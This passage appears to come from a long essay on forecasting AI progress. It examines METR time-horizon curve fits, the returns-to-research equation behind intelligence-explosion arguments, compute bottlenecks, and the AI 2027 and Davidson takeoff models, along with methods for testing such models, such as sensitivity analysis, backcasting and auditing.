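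The "last gasp" curve is an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. The data rarely show where it will flatten until growth has begun to slow. titotal found this with the *AI 2027* team's RE-Bench data. When the ceiling was fitted along with the rest of the curve, it came out close to the scores AI had already reached, which would mean that AI never matches the best human. Lifland thought that fit made no sense, because its ceiling was about 0.5 and the test's reference solutions scored 1.0. He was right to reject it, but his reason came from outside the fitted data. The team's alternative ceilings, from 1.75 to 2.25, made little difference to the date because all of them were above the target of 1.5, whereas a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never have reached it.

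### How closely a forecast should match the past

titotal objected that the main *AI 2027* curves matched METR's history poorly once the model had added the effect of AI on research. The real data would probably fall within the model's 80% range, but titotal thought a good model should not treat them as an edge case.

thezvi's main complaint about the critique was that it demanded too close a fit throughout. He argued that the superexponential curves describe something that has yet to happen, so they need not match earlier years unless somebody designs them to. He thought titotal, as a physicist, was holding a forecast of AI to the standards of physics, when people have to make decisions about AI whether or not a model meets those standards. He did find the poor match suspicious, and he preferred a simpler model with more uncertainty about how strong the acceleration is and when it starts.

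He is right that a poor fit to 2020 doesn't show that growth won't change in 2027. Von Foerster's curve fitted the past very well, and a demographer who had ignored that fit and expected birth rates to fall would have made a better forecast. But a forecaster who uses this defence can't also cite past data as support for the curve. If the acceleration is still to come, the points on METR's chart are not evidence for it, even if they fall on the curve. The forecaster then needs evidence for the reasons to expect a change, such as AI getting better at recovering from mistakes.

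*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, provides the best evidence on what can be concluded from METR's data. It uses a method from school testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each AI system's ability together, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It then tries four curves for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic and a power law, which allow that growth to accelerate; and a curve that levels off.

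All four curves fit the data almost equally well. Their average squared error in predicting success or failure is the same, 0.067, and they score about the same at predicting results left out of the fit. But the straight line gives a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for the date when the horizon reaches 125 years, while the quadratic gives July 2028 to March 2032. With the levelling curve, the horizon hardly ever reaches even one month. Neither 95% interval accounts for the chance that another curve is right.

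A METR researcher expected that older results, going back to GPT-2 in 2019, would rule out some of the shapes. The four shapes still scored alike when the reanalysis added those results, although the longer record has a kink that no single smooth curve follows well. Changing the shape also affected the forecasts more than some large measurement errors did. The post argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length. Accepting this correction would move the average date by only ten months for someone who splits her belief evenly between the two accelerating shapes and expects automated coding at a horizon of 125 years.

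A little algebra explains why the fits are so similar. On the 10% curve, the number of doublings after t months is

9.49 × (x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …), where x = t/45

and stopping after x² gives a quadratic like titotal's. From two years before the starting date to one year after it, the full curve and the quadratic never differ by more than about a third of a doubling. METR's error bars have usually been a full doubling either way. Three years after the start, the full curve is 25 times higher, and nine months later it is infinite.

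Waiting for more data would help tell the curves apart, but perhaps not soon enough. Starting from 15 minutes, the 10% curve takes 19 months to get one doubling ahead of steady growth. It reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 29 months, so a forecaster who needed a gap of that size to distinguish the two would have only ten months' notice. With steeper curves, she would have less. She might learn more by testing the mechanism, for example by measuring how often AI systems recover from their own mistakes and how that rate changes from one system to the next. Similarly, in 1960, evidence about why people have children would have been more useful than another population estimate.

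### One setting and 22 years

The later AI Futures Model has a parameter for this choice, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". A value of 1 gives exponential growth in the horizon, before accounting for any effect of AI on research. A value below 1 makes each doubling easier than the last, and a value above 1 makes each one harder.

This guess can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and a METR note warned in January 2026 that there is little data on its true value. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the range was even wider, because the model lets doublings become harder, and a user who makes them hard enough can delay the date by any amount. With the member's own settings and a value of exactly 1, the model predicts an Automated Coder in 2035. The member put little weight on that date because it also depends on other guesses, such as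 the time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

An adjustable parameter improves on a fixed 10%, but it can represent only curves in which difficulty changes by the same proportion at every doubling. A sudden stop at ten hours, or a slow start followed by a bend, needs a different equation. A forecaster who varies the parameter and publishes the spread of dates has covered one family of curves, and she still has to decide how likely progress is to follow any of them.

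## Feedback between AI and AI research

A superexponential curve describes progress that speeds up, but it doesn't explain why. Most modellers have in mind that AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Whether AI's contribution to research outweighs this growing difficulty depends on two exponents in an equation that economists have long used to study research.

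### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to model productivity. In words, technology improves at a speed that depends on how much effort goes into research and on how much researchers have already found. For AI software,

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the software. It doubles when the same ability takes half as much computation. R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall speed.

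The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes software grow about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, unrelated to the β in METR's success curve, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless research effort rises to compensate.

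While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Now suppose AI takes over all of it and the supply of chips stays fixed. When software needs half the computation, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in step with A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

and growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is larger than β. Modellers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles.

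Take λ = 0.6 and two values of β. Each doubling of A changes the growth rate by a factor of 2^(λ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last:

β = 0.5 (r = 1.2): 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93

β = 0.75 (r = 0.8): 2^(0.15) ≈ 1.11

If the first doubling takes three months, the total time with β = 0.5 is

3 × (1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + …) = 3 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 45 months

however many doublings there are. With β = 0.75 every term is larger than the one before, so the sum has no limit.

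| Doublings | Software level | Months if β = 0.5 | Months if β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22 | 50 |
| 20 | About a million | 34 | 192 |
| 40 | About a trillion | 42 | 1,725 |
| No limit | Infinite | 45 | Never |

The second doubling takes 2.8 months in one case and 3.3 in the other, a difference that would be easy to miss in real data, but forty doublings take three and a half years in the first case and 144 years in the second. A forecaster who knows only that β lies between 0.5 and 0.75 therefore can't tell whether her model predicts an explosion or a slowdown. Using the midpoint, β = 0.625, would hide this uncertainty, because the result would show doublings that slowly lengthen, with no indication that they would shorten if β were slightly lower.

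If we knew r, we would know whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity in 88 months instead of 45.

### Estimates of r

Good data on both research effort and its results are rare. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses some of the best, from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, record its playing strength and how many tests they run each day. The paper converts the gains in strength between 2013 and 2024 into gains in efficiency, and estimates λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83. At that value of r, Stockfish's progress would slow down if it had to do its own research. But the standard error on r is 0.15, so 1 is only a little over one standard error away.

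A common shortcut is to estimate r by dividing the growth rate of the results by the growth rate of the effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives r = 2.4. This is almost three times the careful estimate from the same data, which is below 1. The shortcut is valid only when both quantities have settled into steady exponential growth.

Steady growth causes a different problem, because nobody can tell λ from β if effort and results rise together year after year. In American data from 1948 to 2014, the number of researchers and the productivity of the economy have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are about as useful as three for separating the two exponents. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 0.25 for the whole economy, but they couldn't confidently rule out that λ was zero, in which case the number of researchers would have made no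 difference.

For computer vision, which is closer to today's AI than chess is, their only figure for progress was that efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They combined it with prior assumptions about λ and β and got an r of about 1.4. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden started from that number and adjusted it five times to fit AI that does all AI research.

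| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

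Each adjustment has a reason, but the evidence for some is thin. For the first, Davidson and Houlden chose to double r because small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying it by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Using 1.7, with the other steps unchanged, would give a final r of 1.02. Leaving out the step for fine-tuning and prompting would bring it to about 0.83, the same as for chess.

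Davidson and Houlden give r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the chance of acceleration at about 60%. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. One reader of the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* still worried that people would "mistake the formality of the presentation of these estimates as evidence". The wide range offers some protection against this, as long as people quote it along with the estimate of 1.2.

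In the paper's best-known result, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that AI doing all the research will compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Most of that speed comes from a separate input from r, the jump in the pace of software progress when AI takes over, which they put at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They count software as half of recent AI progress, so an eightfold jump that lasts a year is worth four years of progress even if r is exactly 1. The effect of r is smaller because, at their median settings, each doubling at first takes only 3% less time than the one before, and r falls as software approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is 36 doublings away, near the middle of their range, r reaches 1 after six doublings, when a doubling takes about 12% less time than it did at the start.

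Anson Ho, who helped produce the chess estimate, and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that such figures rest on weak data and on models that omit important factors. Estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all put a lot of probability on values above 1, but Ho and Whitfill think targeted experiments would settle more than further analysis of the same records.

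### Whether scarce compute blocks the loop

In the simple equation, researchers are the only input to research. In practice, researchers usually test ideas for better AI software by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used nine-tenths of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has less computing power for experiments.

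How much that matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Let L be research labour and C the computing power for experiments, and set both to 1 today. Davidson and Houlden's median settings amount to

R = L^0.5 × C^0.5

so with C fixed, 900 times as much labour gives 30 times as much research effort. (They chose 900 to represent 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. After they allow for duplicated work, progress speeds up 15 times.) Someone who thinks experiments are harder to replace might write

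R = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

In that case, 900 times as much labour almost doubles research effort, but no amount of labour can fully double it. Once R stops rising, progress slows for any β above zero because improvements keep getting harder to find. This happens even if r is 3 in the simple equation.

The two equations agree for small changes, since 1% more labour gives about 0.5% more research effort in both. Records of companies that hired and bought chips at similar rates therefore can't show which is right. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

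Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that experiments are expensive and that training a new system takes months, but find possible ways around both obstacles. Davidson and Houlden add that the most informative experiments are about as large as the training run for a leading model. Companies can't do more of these than before, because such runs have grown along with the supply of chips, yet software has kept improving. AI researchers told the *AI 2027* team that with a tenth of the computing power they would expect to progress 40% more slowly, a smaller loss than either equation gives. But they were guessing about the effect of less computing power, so their answer is weak evidence about the effect of 900 times as much labour.

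On the other hand, some of the progress that modellers credit to research may have come from growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which training methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements only help at a larger scale, part of the progress that modellers use to estimate r would not have happened with a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if progress in one kind of software partly comes from progress elsewhere.

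An AI company could test this directly by giving randomly chosen teams extra researchers, extra chips or both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but note that it would be expensive. It would be cheaper to use AI in place of the extra researchers, and cheaper still to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress in each case.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

The simple equation also assumes that twice as good software means twice as much research effort. That may be true once AI does all the research, but today people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues split this assumption into two parts, so that progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if

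r × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to software) > 1

Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. The model measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and treats ability as growing exponentially with the index. Based on past data, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The model sets r to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. With these values, progress accelerates if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

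To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. Studies from around the time of the older model did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2–4% per point. Research also needs more than labour, so making people faster raises total research effort by less.

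But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If AI made engineers 1.4 times as productive over the first ten points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last six, the recent rate would be about 17% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the figure to rise, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

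The value of r is also doubtful. It comes from the same shortcut that gave 2.4 for chess, and the growth rate of software is disputed. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the computation needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and existing estimates are "incredibly uncertain". The table varies only this rate and keeps the other figures fixed.

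| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, even the 9% average would be enough, which changes the conclusion from "not yet" to "already". But the tenfold rate fits badly with the other inputs. Training compute has been growing by a factor of four to five a year. Combined with tenfold better software each year, that should add about 25 points a year to the index, but Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16. With the same compute growth, threefold better software would add about 17 points a year, so threefold is the more believable rate.

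Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a lasting acceleration either. Suppose half the computation in training goes to a step that AI can improve and half to a step that it can't. Even if AI reduced the computation for the first step to zero, training would only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI is likely to help most where a computer can quickly check the result.

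They also describe financial feedback loops. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, so in reality the number of chips won't stay fixed. These loops are slower than the software loop, but they could produce an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. Nobody in the group has yet quantified that version of the condition.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

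In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, computing power for experiments is limited, so writing code faster helps less and less once AI has taken over coding. Further acceleration then depends mainly on research taste, the ability to choose experiments that teach more using the same chips.

The AI Futures Project isolated this effect by modeling what would happen after full automation if taste improved but coding and computing power did not. It counted doublings in how much AI speeds up research, not doublings of software. With the median parameters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone doesn't produce an acceleration. But in 38% of the simulated runs, each doubling takes less time than the last. In 17% of all runs, the doubling time shrinks at least as fast as in the *AI 2027* model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

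The model gives the loop more than a one-in-three chance of being strong enough, but someone who saw only the median run would conclude that it is too weak. Most of the difference from the *AI 2027* model comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI acquires taste. There is little direct evidence about this, so the project looked at how quickly AI had gone from ordinary to expert human performance on other measures.

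Early dates and strong feedback tend to occur together in this model. Of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink faster than in the old model's median case, about twice the share among all runs. This happens partly because some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after that milestone, and partly because the modellers chose to link progress in coding with progress in taste.

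### Five years between two models

Feedback from AI research also explains much of why the superhuman coder arrives five years later in the successor to the *AI 2027* model than in the original. Using Lifland's median parameters, the project divides that delay roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
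| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added to the equations | 1 year |

Part of the two-year item came from an assumption the modellers hadn't noticed they were making. In the *AI 2027* timelines model, an AI that made software research twice as fast would make software grow twice as fast forever. This means setting β to zero in the research equation, so that improvements never get harder to find. The team's separate model of progress after the superhuman coder did include diminishing returns.

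Suppose research teams are growing fast enough to keep software doubling every three months without AI, and AI then doubles the speed of research. If β is zero, after four years software is 16 doublings ahead of where it would have been. If β is 0.5, the growth rate doubles at first and then falls back. By the time software is four times as good as it would otherwise have been, improvements are twice as hard to find, which cancels the help from AI. The lead therefore never exceeds two doublings, or about six months of progress.

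The rest of the two-year item came from how the old model estimated AI's effect on research speed in the years before the superhuman coder. It assumed that an AI halfway to that milestone would also be halfway to its research speedup, on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder makes research five times as fast, an AI halfway there makes it √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. The new model gives these intermediate systems much smaller speedups. The project attributes half of that difference to a bug in the old code and half to the old model's more optimistic method.

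The correction was large compared with the uncertainty the old model did show. Switching that model's time horizon from superexponential to exponential growth moved the date by 20 months, to September 2028. The revision moved it by 59 months, about the whole gap between the medians that Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch had obtained from the original forecast. The new model gives only a 9% chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date.

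The project says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new data did.

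## Testing a model before relying on it

Almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website before the AI Futures Project published corrections for the bug and the missing diminishing returns. Modellers can test for these errors before anyone relies on a predicted date, but each test finds only some kinds of mistake, and the easiest tests don't vary the equations.

### Changing the inputs

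In a sensitivity analysis, a modeller changes the inputs and sees how far the forecast date moves. The simplest version changes one input and leaves the rest alone. Kokotajlo did this with the December 2025 model of the AI Futures Project. Switching his settings from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Adding the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought it back to 2030. Both inputs matter a lot, but Kokotajlo doubted that the other inputs should have stayed fixed. He was least sure about the horizon an Automated Coder would need, because he interprets horizons differently if their growth is exponential.

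Changing one input at a time can also hide an effect completely. Suppose full automation needs both better software and more chips, and a forecaster expects each to take 30 months. Shortening either time to 20 months leaves the date unchanged, because the other input still takes 30. If she tests only single changes, neither input will appear to matter, even though shortening both brings the date forward by ten months.

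A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem by varying all the inputs together. The modeller can then sort the runs by one input and compare the dates at the top and bottom of the list. Ready-made settings are a poor substitute. The *GATE* website has options that set the parameters to their median, 5th-percentile or 95th-percentile values, but setting every input to its 5th percentile does not produce a 5th-percentile result. For example, if four independent inputs have normal distributions and equal effects that add up, only about one run in 2,000 will give a more extreme result than setting all four to their 5th percentile.

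An odd result can prompt someone to look for a fault in a model. In Davidson's takeoff model, a user enters the computation that AI needs to automate every cognitive task, and the gap between that and the computation needed for 20% of tasks. One critic raised both numbers a thousandfold, which made the hardest tasks harder and left the requirement for 20% unchanged. This should not have made easy tasks any easier, but in the model AI automated 6% of tasks, the level at which investors start spending heavily, about two and a half years sooner.

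The critic found the explanation in the code, which calculates every other requirement from those two numbers. For 5% automation, it uses

requirement for 5% = requirement for 20% / gap^(2.5/7)

Automating 5% of tasks takes 27 times less computation than automating 20% when the gap is 10^4, and 316 times less when the gap is 10^7. Assuming that the hardest tasks need more computation therefore makes the easiest ones need less, only because of how Davidson's team filled in the curve.

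The critic noticed this only because the result moved in a surprising direction. A sensitivity analysis won't catch a wrong equation if the results all look sensible, because every run uses the same equation. The *AI 2027* timelines model had no input for how quickly improvements get harder to find, so changing its inputs could not have shown how that omission affected the predicted date.

Epoch AI's *GATE* warns that sensitivity analyses "cannot fully address deeper structural limitations" and lists the model's own. A user can change how much computation full automation takes, but can't see the effect of a shortage of training data, because the equations leave data out. Epoch AI thinks this could make the model's dates too early. The model also leaves out AI's contribution to research in other fields, which could make the economic effects it predicts for AI too small. Physical limits on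 how fast data can move between chips may severely restrict training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations, but GATE cannot represent these limits properly because it treats computation and better algorithms as one quantity.

Even the optional setting for uncertainty assumes that AI can eventually automate everything. A user can make investors doubt this, which makes them invest more cautiously, but as AI improves, the investors always learn that full automation is possible.

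### Fitting other curves to the same data

A modeller who doubts an equation can replace it and repeat the calculation. In March 2026 METR corrected the penalty that had made its curves too shallow, and also tested eleven other ways to calculate a time horizon from the same task results. One allows for occasional failures on very short tasks by capping the success rate at 99.5%, and another uses the same steepness for every AI system. Others use a different type of curve, or average the results of tasks of similar length.

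For recent systems, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. At 131 days per doubling, a 35% cut delays a forecast date by about 80 days, while doubling the 80% horizon brings a date forward by 131 days if that horizon grows at the same pace. Uncertainty about the curve can therefore shift two forecasts in opposite directions if they use different horizons. These date shifts assume that the trend keeps its slope, although older systems' horizons generally changed less.

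METR then tried to correct for errors in the recorded task lengths. Nobody can remove such errors directly, so METR added more of them, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no errors. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The middle column comes from reversing METR's percentage changes.

| Curve | 50% horizon | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
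| METR's standard S-curve | 12 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Success limited to 99.5% | 11 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Same steepness for every system | 8 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull curve, from survival statistics | 11 hours | 6.8 hours |

The four curves all depend on the same very uncertain extrapolation, so their near agreement after the correction is weak evidence that the true horizon is about seven hours. When METR added about as much error as it thinks the data already contain, the horizon rose by between 0% and 150%.

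To compare how well the curves predict, METR removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the results it had left out. Removing single tasks would have made the test too easy, because the curves would still have been fitted to near-copies of them. The version with the same steepness for every system predicted best. METR's standard method estimates a separate steepness for each system, which seems to add more noise than information.

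Predicting results on held-out tasks is a better test of a curve than a close fit, but those tasks still come from the same suite. None takes a person more than 30 hours, so the test can't show which curve would be right for a month-long project. It also doesn't help choose a curve for the growth of horizons over time, where several fit METR's data equally well. All eleven alternatives also measure difficulty by how long people take, which METR calls a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for AI.

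### Running a model backwards

A backcast compares a model's output with what happened in past years. titotal ran the *AI 2027* timelines model backwards to see how much AI had already sped up AI research, according to the model. The modellers had not done this, though their equations made it possible.

The model raised the speed of software research by equal proportions for equal progress until the superhuman coder arrived, then averaged it with a fixed value of 1, which stood for growth in computing power. For example, suppose software research runs at 1.1 times its standard speed today and will reach 5 times after another three years' worth of progress. Three years' worth of progress earlier, it ran at

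1.1 × (1.1 / 5) ≈ 0.24

and the overall speed was

(0.24 + 1) / 2 = 0.62

With Jurkovic's median inputs, titotal got an overall speed of about 0.6 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, and described this as a rise of 66%. (The rounded figures give 83%, but unrounded values such as 0.63 and 1.05 could give 67%.) Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

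The mismatch is even larger for software alone, which is what Jurkovic was estimating. In the model, an overall speed of 0.6 means that software research ran at only 0.2 times its standard speed, and a rise from 0.2 to 1.1 is more than fivefold.

titotal thought the modellers had tried to include Jurkovic's estimate by setting today's speed to 1.1. That would have worked if the speed in 2022 had been 1, but the equation made it much lower. To get both values right, they would have had to set the speed with a superhuman coder to 1.17, so that automating all the coding would hardly speed up research. Few people who expect an intelligence explosion would accept that, so the equation itself needed to change.

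thezvi's general defence, that a curve describing a future acceleration need not match the past, is weaker here because the model contradicted one of its own authors about a period he had lived through. Lifland replied that the team hadn't had time to dig into this part of the critique, which mostly concerned the original version of the model, and that the speedup seemed reasonable to him intuitively. Six months later, the AI Futures Project replaced the method with one that gave much smaller speedups before the superhuman coder. It did not say whether the backcast had prompted the change, but titotal had questioned the right calculation.

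Passing a backcast is much weaker evidence for a model than failing one is against it. Modellers already know what happened and can adjust an equation until it fits, as von Foerster's group did with 24 population estimates. A fairer test would be to fit the model only to data up to 2022, then compare its output with what happened by 2025.

### Giving an old model newer data

Davidson's takeoff model went through something close to that test. His chosen settings put the arrival of AI that could do nearly all cognitive work in 2040, three years before the median of his simulation. In 2025 Crox made two changes to the inputs and reported the effect of each separately.

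| Inputs | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's settings | 2040 |
| Newer growth rates for computation and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Newer estimate of what AI can already automate | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The first change relied mostly on measurements showing that effective compute had been growing about twelvefold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. The second was largely a guess. Crox assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, from a plausible range of 1–10%, and admitted that this was hard to base on data. That assumption cut the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32 and by itself moved the date by eight years, more than the new measurements did.

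Besides new inputs, Crox's headline date of 2030 depended on how it was calculated. It was the average of three scenarios, which gave dates of 2027–28 (central), 2026 (aggressive) and 2035 (conservative). Because the web version of the model was awkward to adjust precisely, Crox calculated these dates in a spreadsheet that left out most of the model's feedback loops. The AI Futures Project reports a similar range, from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, for Davidson's model with newer data.

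The rerun shows that old growth rates can account for about five years of the change even if every equation is right. It doesn't show that the equations are right, because nobody has yet seen AI automate all cognitive work. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the funder he worked for, Davidson says the framework assumes AI will improve through larger and better versions of current methods, without a fundamentally new approach. Updating the growth rates doesn't test that assumption.

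### Code, reviewers and a $500 award

Anyone can run these tests if the modellers publish their code. The critic who found the odd result in Davidson's model then rewrote the curve so that easy tasks no longer depended on hard ones. The critic next assumed that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need only one clever trick to do the rest. This assumption brought full automation forward by a little over a year in the original model and by 3.4 years in the rewritten one. The difference of about two years came from a curve that users of the website could not change separately. The critic had little evidence that the new curve was more realistic, but nobody could have made the comparison without the code.

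A published model may still get little scrutiny. One reader was surprised to find no discussion of Crox's rerun on LessWrong, where it had received about a tenth as many votes as a recent fictional scenario. When people do review a model, it helps to know what they read. One review of Davidson's report, written on a questionnaire, lists the parts the reviewer only skimmed and summarises the method before commenting on it. Those details are more informative than the fact that hundreds of people gave feedback on *AI 2027*.

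Outside reviewers also bring their own judgements. Kannegieter wrote a review of Davidson's report with five arguments for later dates, and Davidson encouraged him to publish it. The newer data then moved the model's date earlier, so a reader who had adopted a later date because of the review would have moved away from the updated model's date. Kannegieter may still be right about what the model leaves out, since neither date has arrived.

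Comparing several forecasters has a similar weakness, even apart from the equations they share. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed 80-fold about the horizon a superhuman coder would need, but for an earlier milestone in their other model, both chose a median of half a month. They may have had good reasons. Still, agreement between colleagues who have discussed a question is weaker evidence than the same answer reached independently.

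The AI Futures Project's $500 award to titotal covered the unrepresentative graph, the argument about release delays, and a set of inputs in the benchmarks-and-gaps model that didn't fit together. In Lifland's version, the time horizon grew from 15 minutes to about two and a half hours over the first 1.8 years, doubling every six and a half months. The doubling time then started at about three months. Plotting these guesses on one graph showed a jump in the pace of progress that nobody had explained, though each guess may have looked reasonable in its own row of a table.

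The team also promised to explain that its "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially once the model included AI's help with research. Without that explanation, a reader might assume the exponential runs are the cautious ones.

A critic working in their spare time raised all of this about two months after publication. A small payment can reward a critic for finding a mistake that both sides recognise, but it is less useful when they disagree about what counts as a mistake. Lifland and titotal still disagreed about the superexponential curve. The list of mistakes that earned the award did not include the bug or the missing diminishing returns, which together changed the model's forecast by more than a year.

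### Playing with the inputs

The AI Futures Project invites visitors who disagree with its guesses to change them on its website. *GATE* has a similar site that redraws its charts when users change the settings and lets them save and compare several runs. Someone who changes one setting and sees the predicted date move by a decade may learn more about uncertainty than from an error bar.

Because nearly everything she can change is a number, she may also wrongly conclude that if she gets the numbers right, the date will be right too. And if she keeps adjusting them until the result matches what she already believed, she may mistake the match for confirmation.

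One early user of Davidson's model reported a run in which AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with a singularity in mid-2028. Davidson's settings gave 2040, so this user must have changed some of them. The result was close to what the user had expected when writing a story about the future, and the user tentatively adopted it for the story. Another commenter worried about people who leave the settings unchanged, and suspected that funders were treating the defaults, which came partly from Cotra's report, as justified when they were arbitrary and out of date.

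These anecdotes show that both problems are plausible, but not how common they are. The closest experimental evidence is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), which found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them, even slightly. Participants adjusted the forecast itself, so the result may not apply to someone who changes the inputs of a growth model. But it suggests that having some control over a model can make people trust it more, even if they have learned nothing about its faults.

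A website could reduce the risk by having visitors choose their inputs before it shows them a date. It could also let them switch between equations. If the date changes while their inputs stay the same, they can't easily conclude that they only need better inputs.

### Auditing how people use a model

Researchers who study models used in public policy have developed broader tests. In *What do I make of your latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2013) proposed "sensitivity auditing", which examines a model's inputs, how people chose the model, and what they use it for. The title comes from Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which a young man suspects a priest of using Latin to confuse him. Readers might suspect the same of an equation they don't understand, such as the nonsense one Eriksson showed his participants.

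An auditor looks for assumptions that the modellers have not stated and checks whether they have kept the uncertainty artificially small. In the *AI 2027* timelines model, she could have asked why every run started from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, and why each superexponential doubling took exactly 10% less time than the one before. She would also look beyond the listed inputs and ask what the equations imply about diminishing returns, though she might have missed that problem, as the modellers did.

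The audit also covers whether the model's output suits the decision it will inform. Suppose a government needs two years to prepare for automated AI research. Even a correctly calculated median date of 2032 is of little use to it in 2026 if the model gives a one-in-five chance of 2028, because the government would have to start preparing immediately to be ready in that case.

An audit has no set standard for passing, and auditors may disagree about which assumptions matter. An audit is most useful before publication, when the modellers can change the model without having to defend a date people are already quoting.

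### Grading the numbers

Another method grades each number separately. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990), in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, introduced NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three appear in any measurement with an error bar. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree describes how people produced it. Researchers often score the pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria.

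Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which a forecaster might use as a starting value, could have this entry:

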